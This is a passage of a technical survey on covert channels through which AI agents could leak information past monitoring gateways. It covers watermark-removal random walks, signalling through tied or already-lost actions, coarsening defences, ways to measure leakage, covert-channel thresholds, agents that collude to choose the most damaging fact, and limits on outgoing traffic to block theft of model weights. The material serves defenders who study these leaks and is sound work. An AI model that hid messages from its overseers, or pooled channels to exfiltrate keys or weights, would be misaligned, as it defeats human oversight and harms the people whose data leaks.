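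This process is a random walk through the set of good answers. The proof assumes that the walk can reach every good answer from every other and doesn't get stuck in a cycle. After enough steps, the probability of ending at any particular answer barely depends on where the walk started. The final text is therefore nearly independent of the watermark's secret key, and a detector flags it about as often as it wrongly flags unmarked text. If half of all edits preserve quality and the detector has a 10% false-alarm rate, the basic theorem guarantees that the attack succeeds about 45% of the time. A version with stronger assumptions about the walk guarantees nearly 90%.

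Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on three watermarks in text from Llama 2. A small model replaced short stretches of text, and other models checked the quality. The detection score below is the number of standard deviations above what unmarked text would give, and text scoring under 1.645 counts as unmarked at a 5% false-alarm rate. GPT-4 then compared the edited text with the original, from −1 (original strongly preferred) to +1 (edited text strongly preferred).

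| Watermark | Detection score before | Detection score after | GPT-4's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 6.24 | 1.63 | −0.09 |
| Unigram | 8.21 | 1.46 | −0.08 |
| EXP | 3.54 | 0.75 | −0.07 |

The average scores fell below the threshold with little loss of quality. The quality checks were essential. When the small model wrote whole texts by itself, GPT-4 judged every one much worse than the watermarked version.

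Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, found that both assumptions were unreliable in practice. To test whether a walk loses all trace of its starting point, they took two answers to the same request, repeatedly edited one, and asked language models which of the two the edited text came from. The edits ranged from single-word changes (up to 1,000) to rewrites of the whole document (up to 100). The models identified the right original in all 4,555 tests, although a few tests needed a stronger model. Despite the editing, a sender could therefore have conveyed 1 bit by choosing between two acceptable answers, provided the receiver knew both.

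The judges were also unreliable. The best one had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections) of only 77% against human ratings. The attacks removed watermarks 26% of the time on average, and only about 10% of the time once people had checked that the quality was intact. Two of the three watermarks tested use the meaning of the surrounding text to resist paraphrasing, which may partly explain the difference from the earlier results. The theorem still holds, since the result of a much longer walk might not depend on its starting point. But a gateway's operator can't rely on a few hundred edits being enough, and would have to pay for each one.

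The edits in Zhang and colleagues' argument preserve quality but can change meaning. An attacker who wants to remove a watermark from an essay needs only another essay that would get the same grade, even if it makes different points. A long enough series of these edits could also erase signals carried by the meaning, which an ordinary paraphraser can't do because it has to preserve the meaning.

An agent's messages usually need to be accurate, not only well written. In the routing example, a report that names the wrong route can be as well written as one that names the right route, and a judge without the private records can't tell which is correct. A walk that could change the route would eventually randomise the 4 bits that the outside agent needs. If the gateway instead keeps the route, the review time and the next step fixed, anything the assistant has encoded in those choices survives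 any number of edits.

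## The trade-off between hidden capacity and task performance

An agent that signals through its actions may have to choose actions that are worse for the task. A gateway that restricts the agent's actions to limit this signaling may also block some good ones. Both the agent and the gateway therefore face a trade-off between information and task performance, and for simple tasks both trade-offs have exact formulas.

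### What a sender gains from a small loss

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses among several actions, and action a scores ℓ(a) less than the best one. Let C(L) be the most information the agent can send per action while losing at most L on average. If the receiver sees every action correctly and knows how good each one is, C(L) is the greatest entropy of any distribution of actions with an average loss of at most L. If the receiver doesn't know how good the actions are, that entropy is still an upper limit on C(L). *An Optimizer's Approach to Stochastic Control Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures* (2013) uses the standard name for C(L), the capacity-cost function. For noisy channels, the function is defined with mutual information instead of entropy.

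The sender does best with probabilities that fall exponentially with the loss:

q(a) = e^(−λℓ(a)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the sender picks λ so that the average loss is L. To see why, take any other distribution p with an average loss of at most L. The relative entropy D(p‖q) can't be negative, and writing it out gives

H(p) ≤ log₂ Z + λL log₂ e.

The right side is exactly the entropy of q, so no other distribution can beat it.

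For example, suppose four actions are worth 1, 1, 0.9 and 0.5. The sender can choose freely between the two best actions, which gives 1 bit at no loss. Using the best three equally often gives log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits at an average loss of 0.033. The exponential rule does slightly better at the same loss:

| Average loss | Capacity per action | How often the sender takes each action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 50%, 50%, 0%, 0% |
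| 0.01 | 1.37 bits | 45%, 45%, 10%, 0.02% |
| 0.033 | 1.67 bits | 38%, 38%, 22%, 2% |
| 0.15 | 2 bits | 25% each |

The sender can reach half of the maximum capacity with no loss in task performance, because two actions tie for best. The third action is nearly as good, so a loss of 0.01 adds another 0.37 bits. The last third of a bit requires more than ten times as much loss, because the sender has to use the fourth action often.

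The routing gateway's limit, h₂(ε) + ε log₂(K−1), is the same function for a task with one right output and equally bad errors. At an error rate of 1.4%, it allowed only 0.163 bits per message because the task had no ties or near-ties. In the tool-call example, 32 combinations of review time and next step were equally good, so the agent could send 5 bits with no loss in performance. An operator who looks for hidden signals by checking for a drop in performance would miss these bits.

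### Players who inform a partner through their moves

*Optimal Use of Communication Resources* (Gossner, Hernández and Neyman, 2006) studies repeated games in which one player knows more than the other about a changing state of the world and communication lowers payoffs or is limited. *Coordination using Implicit Communication* (2011) describes a simple version that the same three researchers had solved in 2003. Alice knows a long sequence of fair coin flips in advance, while Bob learns each flip only after the round. In every round, both name heads or tails, and they score a point if both are right. They can agree on a strategy beforehand, but once the game starts they can communicate only through their moves.

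If Alice always names the correct side, Bob has to guess, and they score in 50% of rounds. If she uses every odd round to tell Bob the next flip, they score in all the even rounds and a quarter of the odd ones, or 62.5% overall.

They can do better by signalling in rounds that are already lost. They divide the game into blocks of three rounds, and Bob names the side that comes up more often in the current block, so he is right at least twice per block. In the first round he gets wrong, Alice's move can't affect the score, so she uses it to tell him what to name in the next block. If he gets the first two rounds right, she has to signal in the third, which sometimes loses them a point. With this scheme, they score in 70.8% of rounds.

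The best possible score follows from what Wittur (2018), in *Optimal use of communication resources with Markovian Payoff functions*, calls the information constraint: Bob can't use more information than Alice's moves send. Each flip has 1 bit of entropy, and Bob's move depends only on earlier flips and moves. On average, the flip and Alice's move together must therefore have at least 1 bit of entropy for someone who knows Bob's move. These two have four possible combinations, only one of which scores. If the players score in a fraction x of rounds, then

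h₂(x) + (1−x) log₂ 3 ≥ 1,

which limits x to about 0.81. Alice and Bob can approach this limit with error-correcting codes. If they could talk for free, they would score in every round, so having to communicate through moves costs them 19% of the points. The left side of the inequality is the routing formula again, with four possible outcomes and an error rate of 1 − x.

An AI agent could use lost rounds in the same way. Once it has failed at a task, its remaining actions may all be equally useless, so it could signal through them without lowering its success rate further.

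### Signalling through a series of decisions

In most tasks, an action also affects what the agent can do later, so the loss from an action has to include those effects. *Communicating via Markov Decision Processes* (Sokota, Schroeder de Witt et al., 2021) studies this case. A sender receives a random message and then performs an unrelated task. The receiver sees the complete record of states and actions and guesses the message. Both get the reward from the task, plus a bonus if the guess is right.

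In the paper's smallest example, three actions earn 4, 3 and 0, and there are two equally likely messages. A sender that always takes the best action earns 4, but the receiver has to guess the message. If the sender uses the second-best action for one of the messages, it earns 3.5 on average and the receiver is always right. Signalling is worthwhile if the bonus for a correct guess is greater than 1. Over a long series of such decisions, the exponential rule reduces the reward lost per bit from 0.5 to about 0.37, because the sender can take the best action 69% of the time rather than half the time.

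For longer tasks, Sokota and colleagues designed a method with three steps:

1. The sender and receiver calculate a policy (a rule giving the probability of each action in each state) that earns a high reward but keeps the actions as random as possible. A setting called the temperature determines how much reward the policy gives up for randomness.
2. At each decision, the sender matches the possible messages to actions using a minimum-entropy coupling, the tool that measured undetectable leakage in the section on monitoring. Averaged over messages, each action keeps the probability it has under the policy.
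3. The receiver repeats the sender's calculations and picks the most likely message.

Sokota and colleagues proved that, averaged over all messages, the sender earns exactly as much reward as the original policy, although it can earn less on particular messages. Signalling therefore loses only the reward that the first step of their method gives up for randomness. A language model that picks its words at random already gives up this reward, whether or not it is hiding a message.

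In one test, the sender had to cross a 4 × 4 grid in at most eight moves. The shortest routes take six moves. There are 20 of them, and all earn the full reward, so the sender can convey 4.3 bits through its choice of route without hurting task performance. Longer routes add more capacity. With 128 possible messages, or 7 bits, the method was at or near the best possible result for both the task and the message. A sender trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, paired with an ideal receiver, conveyed the message correctly only slightly more than half the time.

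Two larger tests used Cartpole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and the video game Pong. The messages were black-and-white images of 256 pixels for Cartpole and 484 for Pong, with one bit per pixel. In both games, the sender transmitted the image without errors and still got the highest possible score. One episode of Pong carried nearly as many bits as the 512-bit encryption key from earlier sections.

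The researchers then replaced some of the sender's actions with random ones, as a gateway that adds noise would. In Cartpole, errors appeared in the image while the score was still at its maximum. In Pong, the sender began to lose games while the image still arrived intact, so noise can damage the task before it damages the hidden message. With a 5% chance of replacement, the sender won about 80% of its games.

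Signalling reduces task performance more when a single action is best and noise hides small departures from it. *Communication over LQG Control Systems* (Rips and Sabag, 2025) analyses a controller that steers a noisy system while sending a message to an observer. For example, a lead drone's flight path could tell the drones behind it where to go. The controller cannot send any information if its cost budget is below the minimum cost of control. Above that minimum, the best strategy adds a signal to the ordinary control actions.

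If the observer sees the state of the system directly and the state is a single number, the capacity is

½ log₂(1 + D/c) bits per step,

where D is the extra cost above the minimum, and c depends on the noise and on how much a disturbance costs to correct. With the dynamics, noise and cost weights of Rips and Sabag's first example, c is about 2.13 and the minimum cost is about 1.13. Spending 10% more than the minimum gives only 0.037 bits per step, and doubling the cost gives 0.31. *Signalling and Control in Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2024) defines the same kind of limit for more general systems and calls it the control-coding capacity.

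### What coarsening costs the defender

If the gateway can determine the right action, it can block all the others without reducing task performance. In the four-action example, it could always pick the first action and reduce the capacity to zero. But operators usually use an agent because it has information that the gateway lacks or can work out something that the gateway can't. The gateway then has to leave the agent some choice, and coarsening may remove distinctions that are necessary for the task.

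Let T(L) be the fewest bits about the task state that the outputs must carry to keep the average loss within L. Information theorists call this the rate-distortion function, and *Rate-Cost Tradeoffs in Nonlinear Control* (2026) studies a version for controllers that act repeatedly on a changing system. If the gateway permits K outputs, they carry at most log₂ K bits in total. An agent that keeps its loss within L uses at least T(L) of those bits for the task, so it can leak at most

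log₂ K − T(L) bits

about everything else. With 16 permitted routes, T(L) falls from 4 bits with no errors to 3.84 at an error rate of 1.4%, which leaves about 0.16 bits, in line with the routing formula.

When actions are numbers, such as prices or steering angles, coarsening has a known worst-case cost. Saldi, Linder and Yüksel (2013), in *Quantized Stationary Control Policies in Markov Decision Processes*, considered a policy whose actions each consist of d numbers. They replaced every action with the nearest of k permitted ones, spread evenly over the range. The total cost, with later costs discounted, then changes by at most

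A × (1/k)^(1/d),

where the constant A depends on the task but not on k. The permitted actions can carry log₂ k bits, so halving this limit on the loss takes d more bits of capacity. Reducing it to a hundredth of A takes 6.6 bits if each action is a single number, but 66 bits if it is ten numbers. Coarsening is therefore much less effective for complicated actions.

A is larger when actions have lasting effects. Suppose an action is one number between 0 and 1, each step costs at most 1, and each step's cost counts for 90% as much as the one before. The highest possible total cost is then 10. If the other constants in the theorem equal 1, A is 90.5, compared with 5 if actions didn't affect later states. With A at 90.5, permitting 1,000 values (10 bits) guarantees a loss of at most 0.09, or 0.9% of the maximum total cost.

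The actual loss can be much smaller than the guarantee, but Saldi and colleagues also proved that no general guarantee can shrink faster than this one as k grows. In their example, the agent has to match its action to a randomly changing state. Each choice among k permitted actions conveys at most log₂ k bits, which limits both how much the agent can leak and how precisely it can match the state. Its average error is therefore at least a constant times (1/k)^(1/d).

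These results apply only when small changes in an action have small effects on both the cost and the next state, so they don't cover file names or software commands.

A defender could also coarsen what the agent sees, because an agent can't leak details it never received. *On the Asymptotic Optimality of Finite Approximations to Markov Decision Processes* (Saldi, Yüksel and Linder, 2015) sorts states into a finite number of groups and proves similar rates for the resulting loss. Its aim was to make policies easier to calculate, but the same rates could help an operator decide how much detail to withhold.

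### The least leakage for a required utility

Tailor describes the trade-off as a frontier. For each level of utility U, the frontier F(U) is the lowest leakage through message content that any protocol can achieve while keeping utility at U or above:

F(U) = inf Σ I(S;Vₜ|A,past),

where the infimum, or greatest lower bound, is over all such protocols. S (the private state), Vₜ (the message content) and A (the task information) are as in Tailor's bound for whole conversations.

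The total leakage of an actual protocol with utility U is then at most

F(U) + design gap + allowances.

The design gap is how much more the content of the agent's messages leaks than it would under the best protocol. The allowances cover channels outside the content. If the design gap is larger, the operator should improve the message format and the tie-breaking rules. If the allowances are larger, retraining the agent won't help much, and the operator should work on the timing and tool channels.

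This inequality follows from the definitions and doesn't provide a way to calculate F(U). The definition of F(U) also doesn't specify how the agents behave under each protocol. Honest agents might leak nothing under a protocol that colluding agents could exploit, so a frontier meant for security should assume the sender that leaks the most under each protocol. Even then, F(U) is zero if a public rule can reach utility U from the task information alone, so it is above zero only when the task depends on judgements that the operator has to leave to the agent.

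Tailor approximates the frontier by comparing defences. These are average results from tests with small open-weight models:

| Defence | Utility | Tasks done exactly right | Decoder's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed format | 0.900 | 83.3% | 0 points |
| Overseer that applies fixed rules | 0.806 | 68.8% | 0 points |
| Cleaning up the text | 0.800 | 74.8% | 18.1 points |
| Paraphrasing | 0.704 | 59.7% | 24.1 points |
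| None | 0.705 | 62.5% | 31.5 points |

These results show no trade-off, because the fixed format had the highest utility and tied for the lowest leakage. One reason may be that Tailor's utility score can include correct formatting and compliance with the rules. But agents with a fixed format also completed the most tasks, perhaps because the tasks called for structured answers. An agent that writes long reports would probably lose more from a fixed format.

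The trade-off also depends on the type of task. In Tailor's tests, leakage was the same for planning and negotiation, but utility was 0.72 for planning and 0.92 for negotiation. High utility therefore doesn't mean that an agent has little room to signal.

To draw the frontier for a real agent, an operator would measure honest performance under each defence, using the same tasks and a score that reflects the work itself. The operator would also need to know how good the agent's alternatives are, and could estimate this by generating many outputs for each task, grouping those that the receiver can't tell apart, and scoring one from each group. The exponential rule then gives an estimate of C(L). This estimate will be too low if the sample misses some good options, which is likely for free text.

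Operators should also search for the code that leaks the most at each level of performance. Tailor's search program rewards candidate codes for leakage and utility, and penalises those whose utility falls below a minimum. The best code found gives a lower bound on the true frontier, and counting the possible outputs gives an upper bound. Tailor recommends that every frontier plot state the tasks, the models and the number of random seeds. Operators should measure again after changing the rules or tools, because these changes can create or remove ties.

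Finally, the operator has to estimate how large a performance loss a leaking agent could hide. Suppose an agent normally completes 90% of its tasks and a leaking version completes 89%. A standard statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 5,700 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each task includes one choice like the four-action example, the leaking version could send about 7,800 bits over those tasks, including 5,700 that it could send without reducing its task performance.

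## Measuring the capacity that remains, and judging whether it is small enough

An operator who has installed a gateway needs to know how many bits can still get past it and how much harm those bits could do.

### Proofs and tests

Counting the outputs a gateway can send gives an upper limit on the remaining capacity. Testing with one program that hides bits and another that tries to read them gives a lower limit, because it shows only what one code achieves.

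An analyst can sometimes find the upper limit for an ordinary program by working out from its code every output it could produce. Metere points out that this kind of analysis yields nothing useful about a language model's outputs. The limit therefore has to come from a gateway that converts whatever the model writes into an item on a known list.

This kind of limit holds for every code, but only if the gateway works as specified. The routing gateway's limit of 4.09 bits is calculated from 17 possible outputs. If a bug lets a stray space through, or the receiver can also see when messages arrive, there are more than 17 distinguishable outputs and the limit is higher.

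Tests can catch such mistakes because they run the real software, but they can't rule out that a better encoding could leak more. In the strictest tests of Tailor's protocol, the estimated leak was at most 0.064 bits, while the worst-case figure was 2.585 bits. Tailor treats decoder results as evidence, not proof, and counts a configuration as inconclusive if the verifier's checks and the leakage estimates disagree. Tailor also requires tests on unprotected channels, where the decoder should succeed, because a broken decoder would otherwise look the same as a working defence.

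The choice of codes matters too. Metere's gateway filters sound, removing frequencies that people can't hear and components far quieter than the loudest one. The filter stopped a sender that used ultrasonic tones and the few audible codes Metere tried, but Metere doesn't claim that it stops all audible codes, since a sturdier one might survive. Metere recommends adding codes that suit each deployment, because an attacker who wants passwords from a bank's agent will hide data differently from one who wants to get past a content moderator.

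### Estimating mutual information from a test

Metere proposes a standard way to score these tests. If X is a randomly chosen hidden bit and Y is the receiver's reading of it, the tester counts how often each combination occurs and calculates

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))]

from the observed frequencies.

In a finite sample, X and Y rarely look perfectly independent even when they are, so this figure is too high on average. The Miller-Madow correction subtracts the expected excess,

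(r−1)(c−1) / (2N ln 2),

where N is the number of hidden bits, and r and c are the numbers of different values that X and Y take. With 1,000 hidden bits and two values each, the correction is 0.0007 bits. Metere replaces any negative result with zero.

A common shortcut calculates capacity as 1 − h₂(a), using only the receiver's accuracy, a. This can give a positive capacity for a closed channel. Suppose a gateway deletes every hidden mark, so the receiver reads 0 each time. If 520 of 1,000 random bits happen to be 0, the receiver is right 52% of the time, and the shortcut gives 0.0012 bits. The mutual information is exactly zero, because a reading that never changes carries no information. In Metere's ultrasonic test, the receiver was right 52.7% of the time after filtering. The shortcut would give 0.002 bits, while Metere's estimate was zero.

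The shortcut can also understate an open channel. Suppose the receiver reads every 1 correctly but misreads half of the 0s. It is right 75% of the time, so the shortcut gives 0.19 bits. The mutual information is actually 0.31 bits, because the receiver is always right when it reads a 0.

An estimate of zero doesn't rule out a small leak. If a receiver gets exactly half of N bits right, its true accuracy could be slightly higher. With 95% confidence, and assuming that 0s and 1s are equally prone to error, the leak is at most about 2/N bits per hidden bit. A test with 1,000 bits therefore can't rule out a leak of 0.002 bits per hidden bit, which is enough to transmit a 256-bit encryption key in about 130,000 uses of the channel. A better decoder might also find a larger leak, since by the data-processing inequality a poor decoder can only lower the measured leak.

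Tailor also reports the decoder's advantage over guessing without messages. In the strictest tests, this advantage was zero, although the estimated mutual information was not. Sampling error may explain some of the difference, but both figures can be correct. Suppose a private fact is "yes" for 10% of people. A quarter of messages raise the probability to 40%, and the rest lower it to zero. The best guess is "no" after every message, so the decoder has no advantage, yet each message reveals 0.23 bits on average. A receiver could use that information to choose which people to investigate.

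### Channels that look empty one by one

In 1994, Browne described a machine with three outputs. Any one or two of them carry no information, but all three together carry about 0.29 bits per clock tick. Browne imagines two analysts examining the machine. One lists many channels, including some that combine several outputs, but never looks at the second output. The other lists far fewer channels, but they cover all three outputs. Every channel on both lists has zero capacity.

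Only the shorter list is complete in Browne's sense, meaning that its channels together account for everything the outputs reveal. An auditor should therefore check that the list covers every output that could carry a signal, then measure those outputs jointly.

Gligor's 1993 guide for evaluators suggests a simpler approximation, adding the rates of channels the sender can use in parallel. This gives zero for Browne's machine. Adding is correct if each channel has its own input and independent noise, but Browne's three outputs share their noise.

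Measuring features of an agent's output jointly takes many more trials as features are added. Ten features with two values each form 1,024 combinations. To bring the Miller-Madow correction for one hidden bit below 0.01 bits, a tester needs about 74,000 trials, compared with 73 for a single feature. Ordinary text has far too many combinations to test this way, so the operator has to rely on counting instead.

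### Budgets for hidden bits

As described earlier, Metere's gateway charges each suspicious message against a budget for its destination. The ledger that tracks this budget works like a bucket of permitted bits. If the bucket holds b bits and refills at r bits per second, it lets through at most

b + rT bits

in T seconds, provided the gateway never charges too little.

With b = 100 and r = 0.001, the limit is 186 bits on the first day and 86 on each later day, so a 256-bit key would take almost two days to leak. If the bucket held 256 bits, the key could leak in one message, however slowly the bucket refilled.

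Metere's estimates are deliberately high, but they can miss information carried by a choice between two equally good plans, because the gateway looks for encoded or incompressible data. To enforce a true limit, a ledger must count the logarithm of the number of alternatives open to the agent for every output. In the earlier tool-call example, that is 5 bits per call after the gateway has standardized the format. The bucket above would then permit 20 calls at once and about 17 a day afterwards, which is too few for most work.

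If each destination has a separate bucket, an agent that can write to 50 cooperating destinations can combine 50 allowances, so the operator also needs an overall limit. If the receiver can see a refusal or delay, the operator must also count the information it conveys in the ledger.

In Tailor's protocol, the operator declares an allowance for each turn. If many plans are acceptable and there is no rule for choosing among them, Tailor advises declaring a larger allowance.

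*Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) assigns budgets along a chain of agents. Each agent receives the previous agent's output, some public input and a secret of its own, and its output may reveal at most εᵢ bits about that secret. If the secrets are independent of one another and of the public inputs, the last output reveals at most

ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_N bits

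about all of them together, because no agent can pass on more about the earlier secrets than it received.

This limit covers only the last output. If the receiver also sees an earlier output, one agent can send a key and another can send the disguised secret, as in the two-turn example, while each stays within a budget of zero.

### Official thresholds

The US government published numerical thresholds in the 1980s in *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a chapter of the Defense Department's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*. Security engineers call this document the Orange Book, and it covers computers that hold information at several levels of secrecy.

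| Rate | Guidance | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Over 100 bits per second | Too high for a secure system | Many computer terminals of the time ran at about this speed |
| Under 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most environments | Some slow channels are part of the system's basic design, and removing them could be very costly |
| Over 0.1 bits per second | The system should be able to record the channel's use, wherever possible | Recording need not slow the system, and lets administrators find and correct serious leaks |

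Gligor reports the capacity of two channels in Secure Xenix, an operating system of the period. One used a table of open files and could carry 47.6 bits per second, so under the guideline it should be reduced if possible. The other used the removal of directories and carried about 0.5 bits per second, which was acceptable but fast enough that its use should be recorded.

Shrinking a channel further can greatly reduce performance. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) shows this for a shared database in which a low-security user's update goes through only if every other user approves it. A high-security user can therefore signal by approving or vetoing. The system can hide the signal by adding random vetoes. With 13 users besides the sender and the receiver, the capacity is 1 bit per attempt without random vetoes. If each user vetoes 10% of updates at random, the capacity falls to 0.15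 bits, and an honest update takes 4.9 attempts on average. At 20%, the capacity is 0.03 bits, but an honest update takes 28 attempts on average.

Gligor concedes that no specific policy justified the figures of 1 and 0.1 bits per second, and advises operators to set their own limits by analysing the threat where they use the system. Two examples in the guide show how far those limits can differ.

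In the first example, a system processes up to 10,000 classified satellite images of about 2 million bits each. A channel that carries 10,000 bits per second takes about 200 seconds to leak an image, so it leaks 18 images in an hour, less than 0.2% of the data. Gligor considers this threat negligible, partly because an audit would very likely detect a channel in use for so long. In the second example, a system generates 64-bit encryption keys that are valid for an eight-hour session. A channel that carries 0.1 bits per second leaks a key in under 11 minutes. Gligor suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second, so that a key would take at least eight hours to leak. The acceptable rates in the two examples differ by a factor of five million.

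The guide also recommends considering how hard a channel is to use, whether normal activity adds noise to it, whether administrators can record its use, and whether a sender can combine it with other channels. It suggests building in adjustable delays so that administrators can change the limit when the threat changes.

The Orange Book's thresholds do not suit agents that send few but valuable messages. An assistant that makes one tool call a minute and hides 5 bits in each sends 0.083 bits per second. That rate is too low for the guideline to recommend even recording the channel, but the assistant would leak a 256-bit key in 52 minutes.

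### The small message criterion

Moskowitz and Kang argue that capacity is not a sufficient measure of security for short secrets, because it is a long-run average. They describe a channel whose first bit takes 1 clock tick to send, the second 2, the third 4, and so on. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the rate falls towards zero and the capacity is zero. Yet if a tick lasts one second, the sender can transmit four bits without error in 15 seconds, and ten bits in about 17 minutes. A channel that sends 100 bits in its first second and only noise afterwards also has zero capacity.

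They propose a small message criterion to use alongside capacity. It specifies what leaks an operator will tolerate in terms of three quantities:

- the length of the message, in bits
- the time the message takes to get through
- its fidelity, since a sufficiently garbled copy may be harmless

They don't suggest values, because these depend on the secret, and they expect operators to tighten the criterion for more sensitive data.

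The number of bits of an encryption key that can leak should be well below the full size of the key. A receiver who has 216 bits of a 256-bit key needs to try only 2⁴⁰ possibilities, about a trillion, which a fast computer can do within hours.

Carrara and Adams (2016), in *Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels*, distinguish fixed-source systems, which are compromised by a small, fixed leak, from continuous-source systems, which are compromised only by a leak that continues at a high enough rate. They also challenge the usual use of Shannon capacity to measure risk, particularly for fixed-source systems.

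### Weighting bits by the harm they do

Quantitative information flow, a field that measures how much programs leak, can weight leakage by its value to an attacker. Let g(a,s) be the receiver's gain from taking action a when the private state is s. Without any message, the receiver's best average gain is

V = maxₐ Σₛ p(s) g(a,s).

If it sees a message z first, it can choose the best action for each message, and its average gain becomes

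V_Z = Σ_z maxₐ Σₛ p(s) P(z|s) g(a,s).

The difference, V_Z − V, is what the leak is worth.

For example, suppose 1% of people have a certain diagnosis. A blackmailer gains $10,000 by threatening someone who has it and loses $500 by threatening someone who doesn't. Threatening people at random loses money, so without more information the blackmailer does nothing. A message that reveals who has the diagnosis is worth $100 per person on average, although it carries only 0.08 bits per person. A thousand bits of unrelated administrative data would be worth nothing to the blackmailer.

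A limit on bits does still limit the average harm. If the receiver's gain is always between 0 and H, and the messages reveal I bits in total about the private state, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality implies that

V_Z − V ≤ H √(½ I ln 2).

| Total leak | Most that the average gain can rise, as a share of H |
|---|---|
| 1 bit | 59% |
| 0.1 bits | 19% |
| 0.01 bits | 5.9% |
| 0.0001 bits | 0.59% |

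Because of the square root, cutting the limit on harm tenfold requires cutting the leak a hundredfold. To keep the rise below 1% of H, the total leak across all messages that could reveal the secret has to stay under 0.0003 bits. Few of the defences in earlier sections come close to that without removing the channel altogether.

### Agents that choose what to leak

An analyst using such weights must specify in advance what an attacker values. In June 2026, Schroeder de Witt argued that capable agents can work this out for themselves, and called the result the strategic confinement problem.

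Lampson's service can hide a few bits of a customer's data in its bill. If the service is an ordinary program, nothing makes it favor one part of the data over another, so those bits are probably a harmless fragment. But suppose the service and its owner have general knowledge about the world in common and can both reason from it. Each can work out that a credit score, say, would be the most damaging thing to reveal, and can expect the other to reach the same conclusion. Game theorists call such an obvious common choice a Schelling point. The service then doesn't need any bits to identify the fact it is sending, so it can use them all for the fact itself, and a single bit is enough if the answer is yes or no.

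Schroeder de Witt accepts that this resembles data compression, with shared knowledge as the codebook. Shannon's theory already allows for any code, so the capacity limit remains correct. What fails is the inference that a small leak does little harm. According to Schroeder de Witt, a capacity limit supports that inference only if at least one of these conditions holds:

1. The sender is not strategic.
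2. The sender and receiver don't share enough knowledge to settle on the same harmful fact.
3. The remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

An operator can sometimes establish the first condition for an ordinary program, but nobody has a complete specification of a trained agent to check it against. The second condition is doubtful for language models. Schroeder de Witt cites studies in which models reliably converged on the same obvious choices in coordination games. However, preliminary work suggests that agreeing on a workable code depends on shared documents and repeated contact. The note is a conceptual argument and reports no experiment in which agents chose the most damaging fact to leak.

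The third condition is often easy to meet if the harm is spread over many bits, but much harder to meet for a single fact. The diagnosis in the blackmail example has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so the capacity has to be lower than that. A capacity just below the entropy is still not enough, because partial information can make a threat worthwhile. The inequality above gives a safer target.

A low average can hide this kind of leak. In the routing example, a limit of 0.028 bits per message still let two agents transmit B with certainty in one message out of 36. If the receiver can recognise the most sensitive incidents from public information, the agents could save their signals for those incidents.

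More capable AI would help both defenders and agents, but Schroeder de Witt expects it to help the agents more. Defenders would mainly get better at monitoring and at reducing capacity, while agents would get better at choosing what to send and acting on it. Overseers commonly test agents by posing as a partner to see whether they respond to secret signals. This test would also stop working once agents can verify each other's identity, because they would ignore the impostor.

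Schroeder de Witt therefore recommends designing systems so that even undetected communication can't cause unacceptable harm. For example, an operator could withhold the diagnosis from the agent, replace encryption keys before they can leak, or require human approval before the receiving agent does anything drastic.

### Keys, model weights and limits on outgoing data

The size of the secret makes an enormous difference at the Orange Book's threshold of 1 bit per second:

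| Secret | Size in bits | Time at 1 bit per second | Tool calls at 5 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no fact | 1 | 1 second | 1 |
| Encryption key | 256 | about 4 minutes | 52 |
| Satellite image from Gligor's example | 2.1 million | 24 days | 420,000 |
| One terabyte of model weights | 8 trillion | about 250,000 years | 1.6 trillion |

For model weights, a limit on capacity is therefore a strong defence even if it is far from zero. But the limit has to apply to all channels together. A thief who could collect 1 bit per second from each of a million simultaneous conversations would have a terabyte in 93 days.

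In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had introduced preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold its model weights, as part of its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards. The weights are so large that a thief has to send out an unusual amount of data, which security systems can detect and block. Anthropic said it expected the limits eventually to become low enough that even an attacker deep inside its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected.

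A simple limit on volume can't be lower than the volume of honest traffic. For a terabyte to take at least a year to leave, an operator would have to limit all outgoing data to about 32 kilobytes, or roughly 8,000 tokens of text, per second. A service that needs to send more can compress its replies or check them against an agreed random seed, as Rinberg and colleagues proposed. None of these limits would protect a 256-bit key, which is only 32 bytes long.
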